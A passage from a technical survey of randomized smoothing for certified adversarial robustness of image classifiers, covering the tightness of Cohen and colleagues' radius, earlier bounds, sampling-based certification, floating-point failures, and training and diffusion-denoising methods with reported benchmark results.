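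They constructed a one-dimensional counterexample with σ = 1. The network labels negative numbers 0 and positive numbers 1, and the system keeps a noisy copy only if it lies below −1 or above 1. For the input −0.1, 18.4% of all copies fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1, so label 0 gets 57.6% of the copies kept. Entering 57.6% and 42.4% into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Entering 18.4% and 13.6% instead gives the correct radius of 0.1.

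The mistake arises because the share of copies that the system keeps also changes as the input moves. Khilji and colleagues proved that using shares of the kept copies is safe if those copies fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a published confidence filter, they found that labels did change within radii calculated in the faulty way.

### In what sense the radius is tight

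Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. For every perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with exactly these probabilities whose smoothed prediction changes. The proof uses the half-spaces again, as the decision regions of this classifier. It assumes that the values for p_A and p_B add up to at most 1, which a tester can always ensure by lowering the upper bound on p_B to 1 − p_A.

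The result is about the set of all base classifiers that share these probabilities. For any one of them, the true radius may equal R or be far larger.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the certified radius equals the distance d from x to the flat decision boundary. A noisy copy of x stays on the same side of the boundary with probability p_A = Φ(d/σ), so the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(Φ(d/σ)) = d. Smoothing leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, because most noisy copies fall on the same side as x. An attacker can therefore change the smoothed prediction with a perturbation slightly longer than d.

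The same example shows that raising the noise level does not by itself increase the radius, even though σ is a factor in the formula. With d = 0.64, the probability p_A is 0.90 at σ = 0.5 and 0.74 at σ = 1, and the certified radius is 0.64 in both cases.

At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier on the number line with an infinite true radius and a tiny certified one. Let σ = 1, and let f return B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. For the input 0, the noisy input lands inside the interval 46% of the time, so p_A is 0.54 and the certified radius is 0.1. But moving the input in either direction makes this less likely, so g returns A at every point on the line. Adjusting the interval's width can make the certified radius arbitrarily small while the true radius stays infinite.

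A deep network's decision regions are not half-spaces, so its smoothed version could also be robust to perturbations much larger than R. Proving this requires knowing more about f, such as a bound on the network's own Lipschitz constant, which *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses.

### How the bound improved

Researchers had tried averaging predictions over noisy copies of an input as a defence before anyone proved a guarantee for it. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first proof in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a standard for computing results from a database without revealing any individual record. The computation includes enough random noise that changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^β, plus a small allowance γ.

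Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and replaced the change to one record with a perturbation of bounded norm. After such a perturbation, the probability of A is at least (p_A − γ)/e^β and the probability of B is at most e^β · p_B + γ. A therefore stays ahead if

p_A > e^(2β) · p_B + (1 + e^β) · γ

For Gaussian noise, a standard formula gives γ for each β, noise level and perturbation length. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the best choice of β is about 0.95. At a perturbation length of 0.195, γ is then 0.064 and the right-hand side reaches 0.90. The certified radius is therefore about 0.20, less than a third of the 0.64 given by Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

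Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy argument with one based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence has an order α, and higher orders give more weight to points where one distribution is much denser than the other. For two Gaussians with noise level σ and centres ‖δ‖ apart, it equals α‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Passing the noisy images through f cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the label distributions before and after the attack is at most this amount.

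Li and colleagues then calculated how large the divergence must be before the most probable label can change:

−log( 1 − p_A − p_B + 2 · [ (p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)) / 2 ]^(1/(1−α)) )

The prediction is safe if the divergence between the Gaussians is below this threshold. Users may choose whichever α gives the largest radius. In the same example, the best α is about 1.5, which gives a threshold of 0.80 and a divergence of 3‖δ‖². These are equal at ‖δ‖ = 0.52, so the radius is 0.52.

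| Bound | Method | Radius for σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | Differential privacy | 0.20 |
| Li and colleagues | Rényi divergence | 0.52 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Hypothesis testing | 0.64 |

Both earlier proofs summarise the difference between the two Gaussians, either by the pair β and γ or by a single divergence. They lose precision because their bounds must also hold for the many other pairs of distributions with the same summary. The Neyman–Pearson lemma avoids this loss by using the full density ratio.

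Later work has shown that the tight bound can also be derived from privacy and divergences. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe a 2020 result by Dvijotham and colleagues that uses hockey-stick divergences. Apart from a constant, each of these is the largest amount by which any region's probability under one distribution can exceed a fixed multiple of its probability under the other. Two such divergences with well-chosen multiples are enough to recover the tight certificate. The same quantity determines the smallest γ for a given β in differential privacy. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives the smoothing guarantee from f-differential privacy, a newer definition that describes privacy by the errors a hypothesis test must make.

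### The smoothed classifier as a Lipschitz function

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that links smoothing to the margin certificate for Lipschitz networks. The smoothed score p_c(x) is the probability that f assigns class c to a noisy copy of x. They showed that, for any base classifier f, Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) is Lipschitz in x with constant at most 1/σ in the ℓ2 norm.

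The proof first bounds how fast the smoothed score p_c can change. Of all the base classifiers that give the same score at x, a half-space makes it change fastest, as in the earlier proof. With σ = 0.5, the score can change by at most 0.80 per unit of distance when it is 0.5, by 0.35 when it is 0.9, and by 0.05 when it is 0.99. Φ⁻¹ gets steeper towards 0 and 1 by exactly enough to offset this decrease. Its slope is 2.5 at a score of 0.5 and 5.7 at 0.9, and multiplying it by the score's maximum rate of change gives 2 in both cases. Φ⁻¹(p_c) can therefore change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the score.

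The certified radius follows in two lines. A perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. The gap between them therefore stays positive as long as

2‖δ‖/σ < Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)

and rearranging gives ‖δ‖ < R.

This is a margin certificate with radius Δ/(2L), where the margin Δ is the gap between the two transformed scores and L is 1/σ. The certificate for Lipschitz networks had √2 in place of 2 because it bounded the movement of the whole score vector. Here the bound applies to each score separately, so one can fall by the full amount while the other rises by the same amount.

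Large certified radii depend on transforming the scores by Φ⁻¹. Salman and colleagues also proved a Lipschitz bound of √(2/π)/σ for the untransformed scores, which is about 1.60 at σ = 0.5. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so this bound can never certify a radius above 1/(2 × 1.60) = 0.31. Their second proof implies a better constant of 0.80, the steepest slope a score can have, but this still limits the radius to 0.63. With Φ⁻¹, a base classifier that returns A for 99.9% of noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.5 × 3.09 = 1.55.

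The constant 1/σ depends only on the noise, so unlike a product of layer constants, it does not change with the number of layers. The radius then depends on how consistently the base classifier recognises an image under heavy noise.

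## Computing a smoothing certificate from samples

The radius formula requires p_A, the top class's probability under noise, which testers estimate by running the base classifier f on many noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues gave a procedure for certifying an image, which computes a statistical lower bound on p_A, and one for classifying it that takes less computation.

### The certification procedure

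1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image and run f on each. Call the most frequent label A.
2. Draw n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many f labels A. Call this count k.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound p, which is the value of p_A at which a count of k or more would have probability exactly α.
4. If p is above one half, return A with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Suppose f labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "panda". With α = 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is 0.897. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.63, compared with 0.64 if p_A were known to be exactly 0.9. The procedure assumes that a single rival class could have all the remaining probability, so p must exceed one half.

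Step 2 needs fresh copies because the winning class's share of a sample tends to exceed its true probability. If two classes each have probability one half, either may lead by chance. Testing the leader on the same sample means the error can occur with either class, which doubles the failure probability to 2α. With separate samples, a wrong choice in step 1 usually makes the procedure abstain, since the wrong class rarely gets more than half of the new copies.

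The failure probability α is the maximum chance that the procedure returns a false certificate, meaning that the smoothed classifier g gives another class somewhere within the stated radius. This chance comes only from the random noise, and the limit applies to each image separately. At α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates across 10,000 images is at most ten. α does not cover whether A is the true label, which testers check against the test set's labels.

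### Prediction and abstention

To classify an image without certifying it, the tester only needs to know which class the classifier returns most often under noise. The prediction procedure draws n noisy copies, takes the two most frequent labels, and computes the probability that fair coin flips would split their combined votes at least as unevenly. If this probability is at most α, the procedure returns the leading label; otherwise it abstains. With 60 votes for "panda" and 30 for "gibbon", the probability is about 0.002, so the procedure abstains at α = 0.001. It would return "panda" at the same α if the votes were 600 and 300.

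On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius cannot change g's prediction, but it may reduce A's lead until the procedure can no longer detect it.

Prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, and 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images; certifying all of them would take about 64 days on one processor.

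### The sampling ceiling

Even if f labels every copy A, the certified radius is limited. If the true probability is p, then all n copies agree with probability pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the p for which this equals α:

pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n)

With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. With n = 10,000, the radius is 3.20σ. A classifier that returned A for every possible image would have an infinite true radius, but its certified radius would still be no larger than these values.

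Extra samples raise the maximum certifiable radius very slowly. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 agreeing copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million. This limit causes a sudden drop in certified accuracy. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) reports tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25, where certified accuracy was 46.8% at a radius of 0.75. At a radius of 1 it was zero, because the maximum certifiable radius was 3.81 × 0.25 = 0.95. In practice, larger radii require more noise.

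### Bounding the runner-up as well

The procedure does not use the runner-up's probability, p_B, so it abstains on some images that the radius formula could certify. If p_A is 0.45 and p_B is 0.2, the formula gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5, but the procedure abstains because p_A is below one half. Certifying such an image requires an upper bound on p_B.

The tester does not know which class is the true runner-up, so they compute a bound for every class. If each of 1,000 bounds has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, one will be wrong on average. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of bounds, which keeps the chance of any error below α. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and an α of 0.1%, this reduces each bound's chance of being wrong to one in a million and widens the margins of error by about 50%.

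In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues reduce the number of bounds by grouping classes. Suppose the first 100 copies give 50 votes for "panda", 20 for "gibbon", 12 for "lemur" and 18 spread over other classes. Their class partitioning method starts with three groups: the leader, the runner-up and everything else. The third group has 30 votes, more than the runner-up's 20, so the method moves that group's largest class, "lemur", into its own group. The remaining classes have 18 votes, fewer than the runner-up, so the method stops with four groups.

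The tester then draws fresh copies and computes a lower bound for "panda" and an upper bound for each of the other three groups, each with a risk of α/4 of being wrong. The highest upper bound serves as p_B. This is safe because a group is at least as probable as any class in it. On ImageNet the method usually needed three to five groups and required no extra forward passes. It did about as well as the full correction at high noise and Cohen and colleagues' procedure at low noise, with some improvement in between.

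Delattre and colleagues criticise earlier work for allowing each bound a risk of α/2 however many classes there are, and they give a counterexample in which such intervals fall short of their stated coverage. For the radius alone, however, α/2 is enough if the tester picks A from a separate sample. The tester sets p_B to the highest of the other classes' upper bounds, which can be too low only if the bound for the true runner-up is too low. The true runner-up is one fixed class, even though the tester cannot identify it. Only two errors are therefore possible, one for A and one for the runner-up, and their total risk is at most α. The stricter correction is necessary only for a claim about all the classes' probabilities at once.

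### Certifying with fewer samples

The simplest way to save time is to draw fewer copies and accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) tried this in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, using Cohen and colleagues' models with α = 0.001. The last column of the table gives their average radii on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The other columns follow from the Clopper–Pearson bound.

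| Copies | Ceiling | Radius if 90% of copies agree, σ = 0.5 | Average radius measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.276 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.56 | 0.430 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.61 | 0.501 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.63 | – |

Across four noise levels on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 copies instead of 10,000 reduced the average radius by 13% to 19%, and using 100 reduced it by 45% to 49%. The reductions on ImageNet were larger, at 18% to 30% with 1,000 copies and 51% to 56% with 100.

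Seferis and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb for images with p_A above about 0.8. Sampling only n copies reduces the radius by a fraction 1.64 · z/√n of what unlimited sampling would give, where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. The reduction is 16% for 1,000 copies and 51% for 100. A tester can use the rule to judge when further sampling is unlikely to reach a required radius. The rule relies on approximations, but the certificates do not, because each still uses an exact bound.

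The guarantee is still per input. The main drawback is the loss of large radii, since with 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.5, no image can get a radius above 0.75. The published algorithm also uses the same sample to pick the class and bound its probability, which can double the failure probability. Picking the class from a small separate sample would fix this.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives similar savings under weaker assumptions and extends the method to models that answer in text. A second classifier sorts the answers into categories such as harmful and harmless, and the guarantee depends on a bound on that classifier's error rate.

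### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy copies with a calculation. Their method, published in April 2026, works as follows:

1. Run the clean image through the network once, and compute how its final features respond to a slight change in each pixel.
2. Assume that the features change in proportion to the noise, and approximate the resulting class scores by a Gaussian distribution.
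3. Convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion formula is known as the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 such lists, count how often A has the highest probability, and use the count in the Clopper–Pearson bound and the radius formula.

Drawing the lists needs no further passes through the network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, the time per image fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds, a 494-fold speedup. The next table gives certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and the time per image on a data-centre processor.

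| Method | Trained on noisy images | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | No | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Standard smoothing | Yes | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | No | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 0.7 |

The results of Lin and colleagues contradict their claim that the method preserves the formal guarantee. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1 requires p_A to be at least Φ(2), or 97.7%. The method's lower bound on p_A is that high for 75.2% of the images. When Lin and colleagues ran real noisy copies through a network trained in the same way, the correct class provably had more than half the probability on only 8.4% of the images. The method's lower bound must therefore be far too high for about two thirds of the images.

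The error comes from the added assumptions. Step 2 is an approximation for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 28. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the softmax of the Gaussian scores when those scores vary little. They do not bound the error in step 2 or subtract either error from the radius. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the error from drawing a finite number of lists, so drawing more lists makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the other two errors.

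The certificates also do not apply to the class that the method itself returns. The smoothing theorem compares the outputs of one fixed base classifier under noise centred on two nearby images, but the method uses a different linear approximation for each image. None of the radii it gives is therefore a valid guarantee.

### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, from November 2026, offers an explicitly weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski run the full certification on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images and use the results to tune a proxy, a test that takes little compute. For a new image, the proxy draws one noisy copy and accepts the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class is above a threshold.

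A false approval occurs when the proxy approves a prediction that an attack has changed. This can happen only to images that the full procedure could not certify, so the calibration measures how often the proxy approves those. The attack may also make approval more likely, but the probability of approval under noise is a smoothed function, so the smoothing theorem limits how much a perturbation can raise it. To keep false approvals below 5% at a radius of 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the calibration must keep the rate on clean images below Φ(−1.645 − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%.

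On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, standard smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70.06% of predictions at this radius, counting correct and incorrect ones. The proxy approved 56.11%, with a measured false-approval rate of 2.29%. It needs one forward pass for the approval and 50 for the majority vote that picks the label, which reduces computation 39-fold overall. If the system runs the full certification whenever the proxy does not approve a prediction, it approves 72.35% of predictions but is only 2.4 times faster than standard smoothing.

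The proxy does much worse at larger radii. At 0.5 it approved 29.01% of predictions, compared with 54.65% for standard smoothing. At 0.75 the permitted error rate on clean images would be 0.08%. The method always counts one extra error as a precaution, so 500 calibration images are too few to establish a rate that low. The paper gives no standard proxy result for that radius.

The guarantee is an average over future inputs and over the choice of calibration images. It does not bound the error rate for any particular image, and the rate for a single class can exceed 5%. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. The clean images behind future inputs must come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so an attacker who can choose which images to submit, and not just how to perturb them, can exceed the limit.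 The method suits large-scale monitoring better than decisions where each error does serious harm.

### Certificates that fail in floating-point arithmetic

The smoothing theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Voráček and Hein showed that rounding can invalidate a certificate even when the proof and the sampling are correct.

Their simplest example has one pixel and σ = 0.5. The base classifier subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the input exactly and 0 otherwise. With exact numbers it would always return 1. Suppose instead that the computer keeps three significant digits, so that 210/255 becomes 0.824, and that the noise is 0.0123:

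- For a pixel value of 0.824, the noisy value is 0.8363, which rounds to 0.836. Subtracting 0.824 gives 0.012, and adding it back gives 0.836 again, so the output is 1.
- For a pixel value of 0, the noisy value is 0.0123. Subtracting 0.824 gives −0.8117, which rounds to −0.812. Adding 0.824 gives 0.012, so the output is 0.

Rounding leaves a trace of the original pixel value in the noisy one. In single precision or better, the trace is far too small to see but just as easy to detect. All 100,000 noisy copies of the pixel value 210/255 were classified as 1, and Voráček and Hein certified a radius of 1.26 around it. The value 0 is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but only 46% of its noisy copies were classified as 1. The smoothed prediction there is therefore 0, which contradicts the certificate.

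The proof relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images overlapping heavily, but after rounding they may hardly overlap. Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass a certification test on known images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) had already described floating-point attacks on certified models, but it did not examine how the attacks' success relates to the failure probability that smoothing allows.

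Image pixels take only 256 values, so the repair rounds each noisy pixel to the nearest whole brightness step before the network receives it. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including one that begins by rounding. After rounding, a noisy pixel has a limited number of possible values, and software can compute their probabilities to any required precision. The tester uses random 64-bit integers to draw values with these probabilities, instead of adding floating-point noise to the image.

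Certification took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with the repair and 9.82 without it when the tester reused the same noise for every image. Fresh noise for each image raised the time to 31.7 seconds. Reuse leaves the failure probability for each image unchanged, but false certificates may occur on many images at once. The repair left certified accuracy almost the same for ordinary networks. In the one-pixel example, it reduced the certified radius from 1.26 to 0.6, which no longer reaches the point where the prediction changes.

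## Building classifiers that tolerate noise

The base classifier's accuracy under noise limits how good a smoothing certificate can be. Lin and colleagues point out that the predictions of a network trained only on clean images can fluctuate a great deal under noise, so its certified accuracy is much lower than that of a network trained on noisy images. Nobody can improve the radius formula without knowing more about the base classifier, so much of the work since 2019 has gone into improving the classifier itself.

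### Why noise trades accuracy for radius

To certify a radius r, the base classifier must return the top class with probability at least Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.5, this is 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1. More noise lowers the threshold but also obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, the lost detail outweighs the lower threshold at this radius, and certified accuracy falls from 49% to 46% to 38% as σ rises. At a radius of 1, σ = 0.25 no longer gives the highest accuracy. It certifies no images, because the limited number of noisy copies caps its radius at 0.95.

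The best noise level therefore depends on the radius. Cohen and colleagues started this line of work in 2019 with the ImageNet results in the table.

| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19 | 44 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12 | 44 |

(The original table lists σ = 0.5 for the radius of 2.0. That must be a slip, since 100,000 copies can certify at most 1.9 at that noise level.)

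Raising σ further eventually stops helping at any radius. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses a class that occupies a narrow cone in image space. The certified radius of a point inside the cone first grows with σ, then shrinks to zero as the noise moves more copies of the point out of the cone.

### Four ways to train the base classifier

Cohen and colleagues used the simplest method, noise augmentation. Each time a training image comes up, the engineer adds fresh Gaussian noise at the σ planned for certification and lowers the usual cross-entropy loss:

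E[ −log F_y(x + η) ]

where F_y is the probability that the network gives to the true class y, and η is the noise.

Salman and colleagues added adversarial training in a method called SmoothAdv. Their attack looks for a perturbed image x′ within a budget ε that maximises

−log E[ F_y(x′ + η) ]

The logarithm is now outside the average, which makes a large difference. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another. An attack that lowers the 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the average of the two losses from 2.4 to 4.7, but lowers the average probability only from 0.455 to 0.450. An attacker using the average loss can therefore raise it a lot while hardly affecting the vote. Cohen and colleagues had tried the average-loss version and found it ineffective.

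For each training image, SmoothAdv draws up to eight noise vectors, uses them to estimate the gradient, and runs several attack steps. It then adds the same noise vectors to the perturbed image and trains on the results. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 43% to 58% at 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates. The attack is a heuristic, but the certificates hold regardless of the training method.

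The attack steps make SmoothAdv slow. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, removed them and put the certified radius itself into the loss:

−log p_y + (λσ/2) · max( γ − [Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)], 0 )

Here p_y and p_B are the probabilities of the true class and its closest rival, averaged over 16 noisy copies of each image for CIFAR-10. The loss uses averaged probabilities instead of vote counts because a count does not change when the weights move slightly, so it has no useful gradient. The second term applies only to images that the averaged probabilities already classify correctly. It drops to zero once the bracket reaches γ, which keeps training stable, since Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep near 1. With the paper's setting of γ = 8, the loss stops rewarding a larger radius at 4σ, just above the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify.

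MACER took 62 hours to train on CIFAR-10 and SmoothAdv took 83. Zhai and colleagues also reported a larger average certified radius for MACER. They introduced this measure, which is the mean certified radius over the test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. At σ = 0.25 they reported 0.556 for MACER and 0.538 for SmoothAdv. But Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, found that the MACER code had evaluated only 500 of the 10,000 test images. On the full set MACER scored 0.531 and SmoothAdv 0.544, so MACER's only remaining advantage was faster training.

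Jeong and Shin's own method adds a second term to noise augmentation:

−log F_y(x + η) + λ · CE( F(x + η), F̄(x) )

F̄(x) is the average prediction over the noisy copies, and CE is the cross-entropy between it and the prediction for a single copy. The term is lowest when the network makes the same confident prediction for every copy. If it does so perfectly, p_A is 1 and the radius is as large as sampling allows. Two noisy copies per image are enough. At σ = 0.5, training with this term took 8.7 hours and raised the average certified radius to 0.737, from 0.525 with noise augmentation, but clean accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.0%. The best SmoothAdv model reached a radius of 0.717 and took 23.1 hours to train.

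### What the average certified radius rewards

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared the methods on equal terms and argued that the field had been optimising the wrong metric. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5. CAT-RS is a 2023 method that uses different losses for easy and hard images, and the last row is a method they built to support their argument.

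| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Easy images only | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

As the average radius goes up, accuracy at radius 0 mostly goes down, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply as p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds 0.76σ to its radius, about as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.78 on a hard one. Raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing, because the radius stays at zero until p_A exceeds 0.5.

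A classifier that ignores its input can have a larger average certified radius than a useful one. Suppose a balanced two-class test set is evaluated with σ = 1. One classifier always returns the first class, and the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. With 50 copies per image, the constant classifier's average radius is 0.565 and the useful classifier's is 0.544. The constant classifier's average is slightly smaller than the other's with 100 copies, but larger again with 200. At the usual 100,000 copies, the averages would be about 1.9 for the constant classifier and 1.3 for the useful one.

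No published method is as bad as that, but Sun and colleagues found that all the specialised methods they tested had lower p_A on hard images than plain noise augmentation. They then asked how much of the progress they could reproduce by neglecting hard images on purpose. Starting from noise augmentation, they made three changes:

- After a warm-up period, they threw out every training image whose p_A was below a threshold.
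- They sampled the remaining images more often the larger their certified radius was.
- For images the network already handled well, they searched for noise vectors of the same length that still caused an error, and trained on those.

This gave the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. On ImageNet it achieved between 85% and 97% of the best method's gain over noise augmentation.

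The argument against the metric is convincing, but as Sun and colleagues say, it does not make the training methods worthless. At a radius of 1.5, certified accuracy rose from 9.4% to 29.0%, which is useful to anyone who needs protection at that distance. Whether that gain justifies losing nine points of clean accuracy depends on the use, and a single average does not show this trade-off. In their example, a face recognition system could score well without ever learning to recognise certain faces.

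They propose two replacements. If everyone certifies with the same number of copies, researchers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. If the number varies, they should publish the whole distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated from many copies. One model is clearly better than another if, for every p between 0.5 and 1, it has a p_A of at least p on a larger share of the test images.

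### Removing the noise before classifying

All these methods need a specially trained classifier. In 2020, Salman and other colleagues avoided this with denoised smoothing, which puts a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33% at a radius of 0.5, because the denoisers of the time were not good enough.

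Image generators supplied better ones. A diffusion model learns to undo noise at many levels. In training, it receives

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the time step t increases. From x_t the model predicts the noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, plugged a public diffusion model and a public classifier into denoised smoothing without retraining either. Their method handles each noisy copy as follows:

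1. Find the time step whose noise matches σ, which means (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ². The diffusion model's pixels run from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.5 on the usual scale counts as 1 here, and α_t must be 0.5.
2. Add the noise to the image and multiply the result by √α_t, in this case 0.71. The diffusion model now sees the kind of input it trained on.
3. Run the diffusion model once, subtract the noise it predicts, and undo the scaling. This gives an estimate of the clean image.
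4. Classify the estimate.

The votes then go through the usual certification procedure.

Diffusion models normally remove noise over hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues used a single step because each ordinary step also adds a little fresh noise, which destroys information about the original image. A single step produced blurry but mostly faithful images, while many steps produced realistic images that sometimes showed something different from the original. A sampler that adds no fresh noise does better than a single step. With a Wide-ResNet classifier at σ = 1, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35.8% to 53.8%, but required 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy.

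Training the diffusion model on many noise levels also improved accuracy. At σ = 0.5, the classifier labelled 60.1% of images correctly with a diffusion model trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

On ImageNet, the combination certified far more images at small radii than any earlier method:

| ImageNet, certified accuracy (%) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
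|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The model that scored 71.1% had a clean accuracy of 82.8%. At the largest radius, 3.0, the method did much worse than its predecessors. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is very heavy, the diffusion model generates content that wasn't in the original image. They also used only 10,000 noisy copies per image, which limits the radius they can certify to 3.2 for σ = 1, so part of the shortfall at 3.0 probably comes from the small number of samples.

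The classifiers had been trained on much more data than the ImageNet or CIFAR-10 training sets, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone had a certified accuracy of 55.7% at a radius of 0.5, below several earlier methods. A short round of fine-tuning on denoised images raised this to 63.8%, providing most of the gain that had come from the extra data. The larger pretrained classifier reached 65.5% after the same fine-tuning.

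Fine-tuning helps because the denoised image never exactly matches the original. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the difference as σ times the error in the predicted noise, so the classifier's inputs differ more from ordinary images as σ grows. Their remedy resembles adversarial training, but the attack adjusts the noise vector for each training image to make the denoised image as hard as possible to classify, and the classifier trains on the result. They report new best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

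Other successors change the denoising. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model, and reports higher certified accuracy than eight other methods. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) goes back to using several denoising steps, with guidance. Taking five votes instead of one lowered its clean accuracy on ImageNet but raised its certified accuracy, probably because voting makes predictions on easy images more consistent.

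### Choosing the noise level for each image

The best σ depends on the image as well as the radius. A classifier may still recognise a clear picture of a ship under heavy noise that would hide a small bird. However, trying several noise levels on each image and reporting the largest radius does not give a valid certificate.

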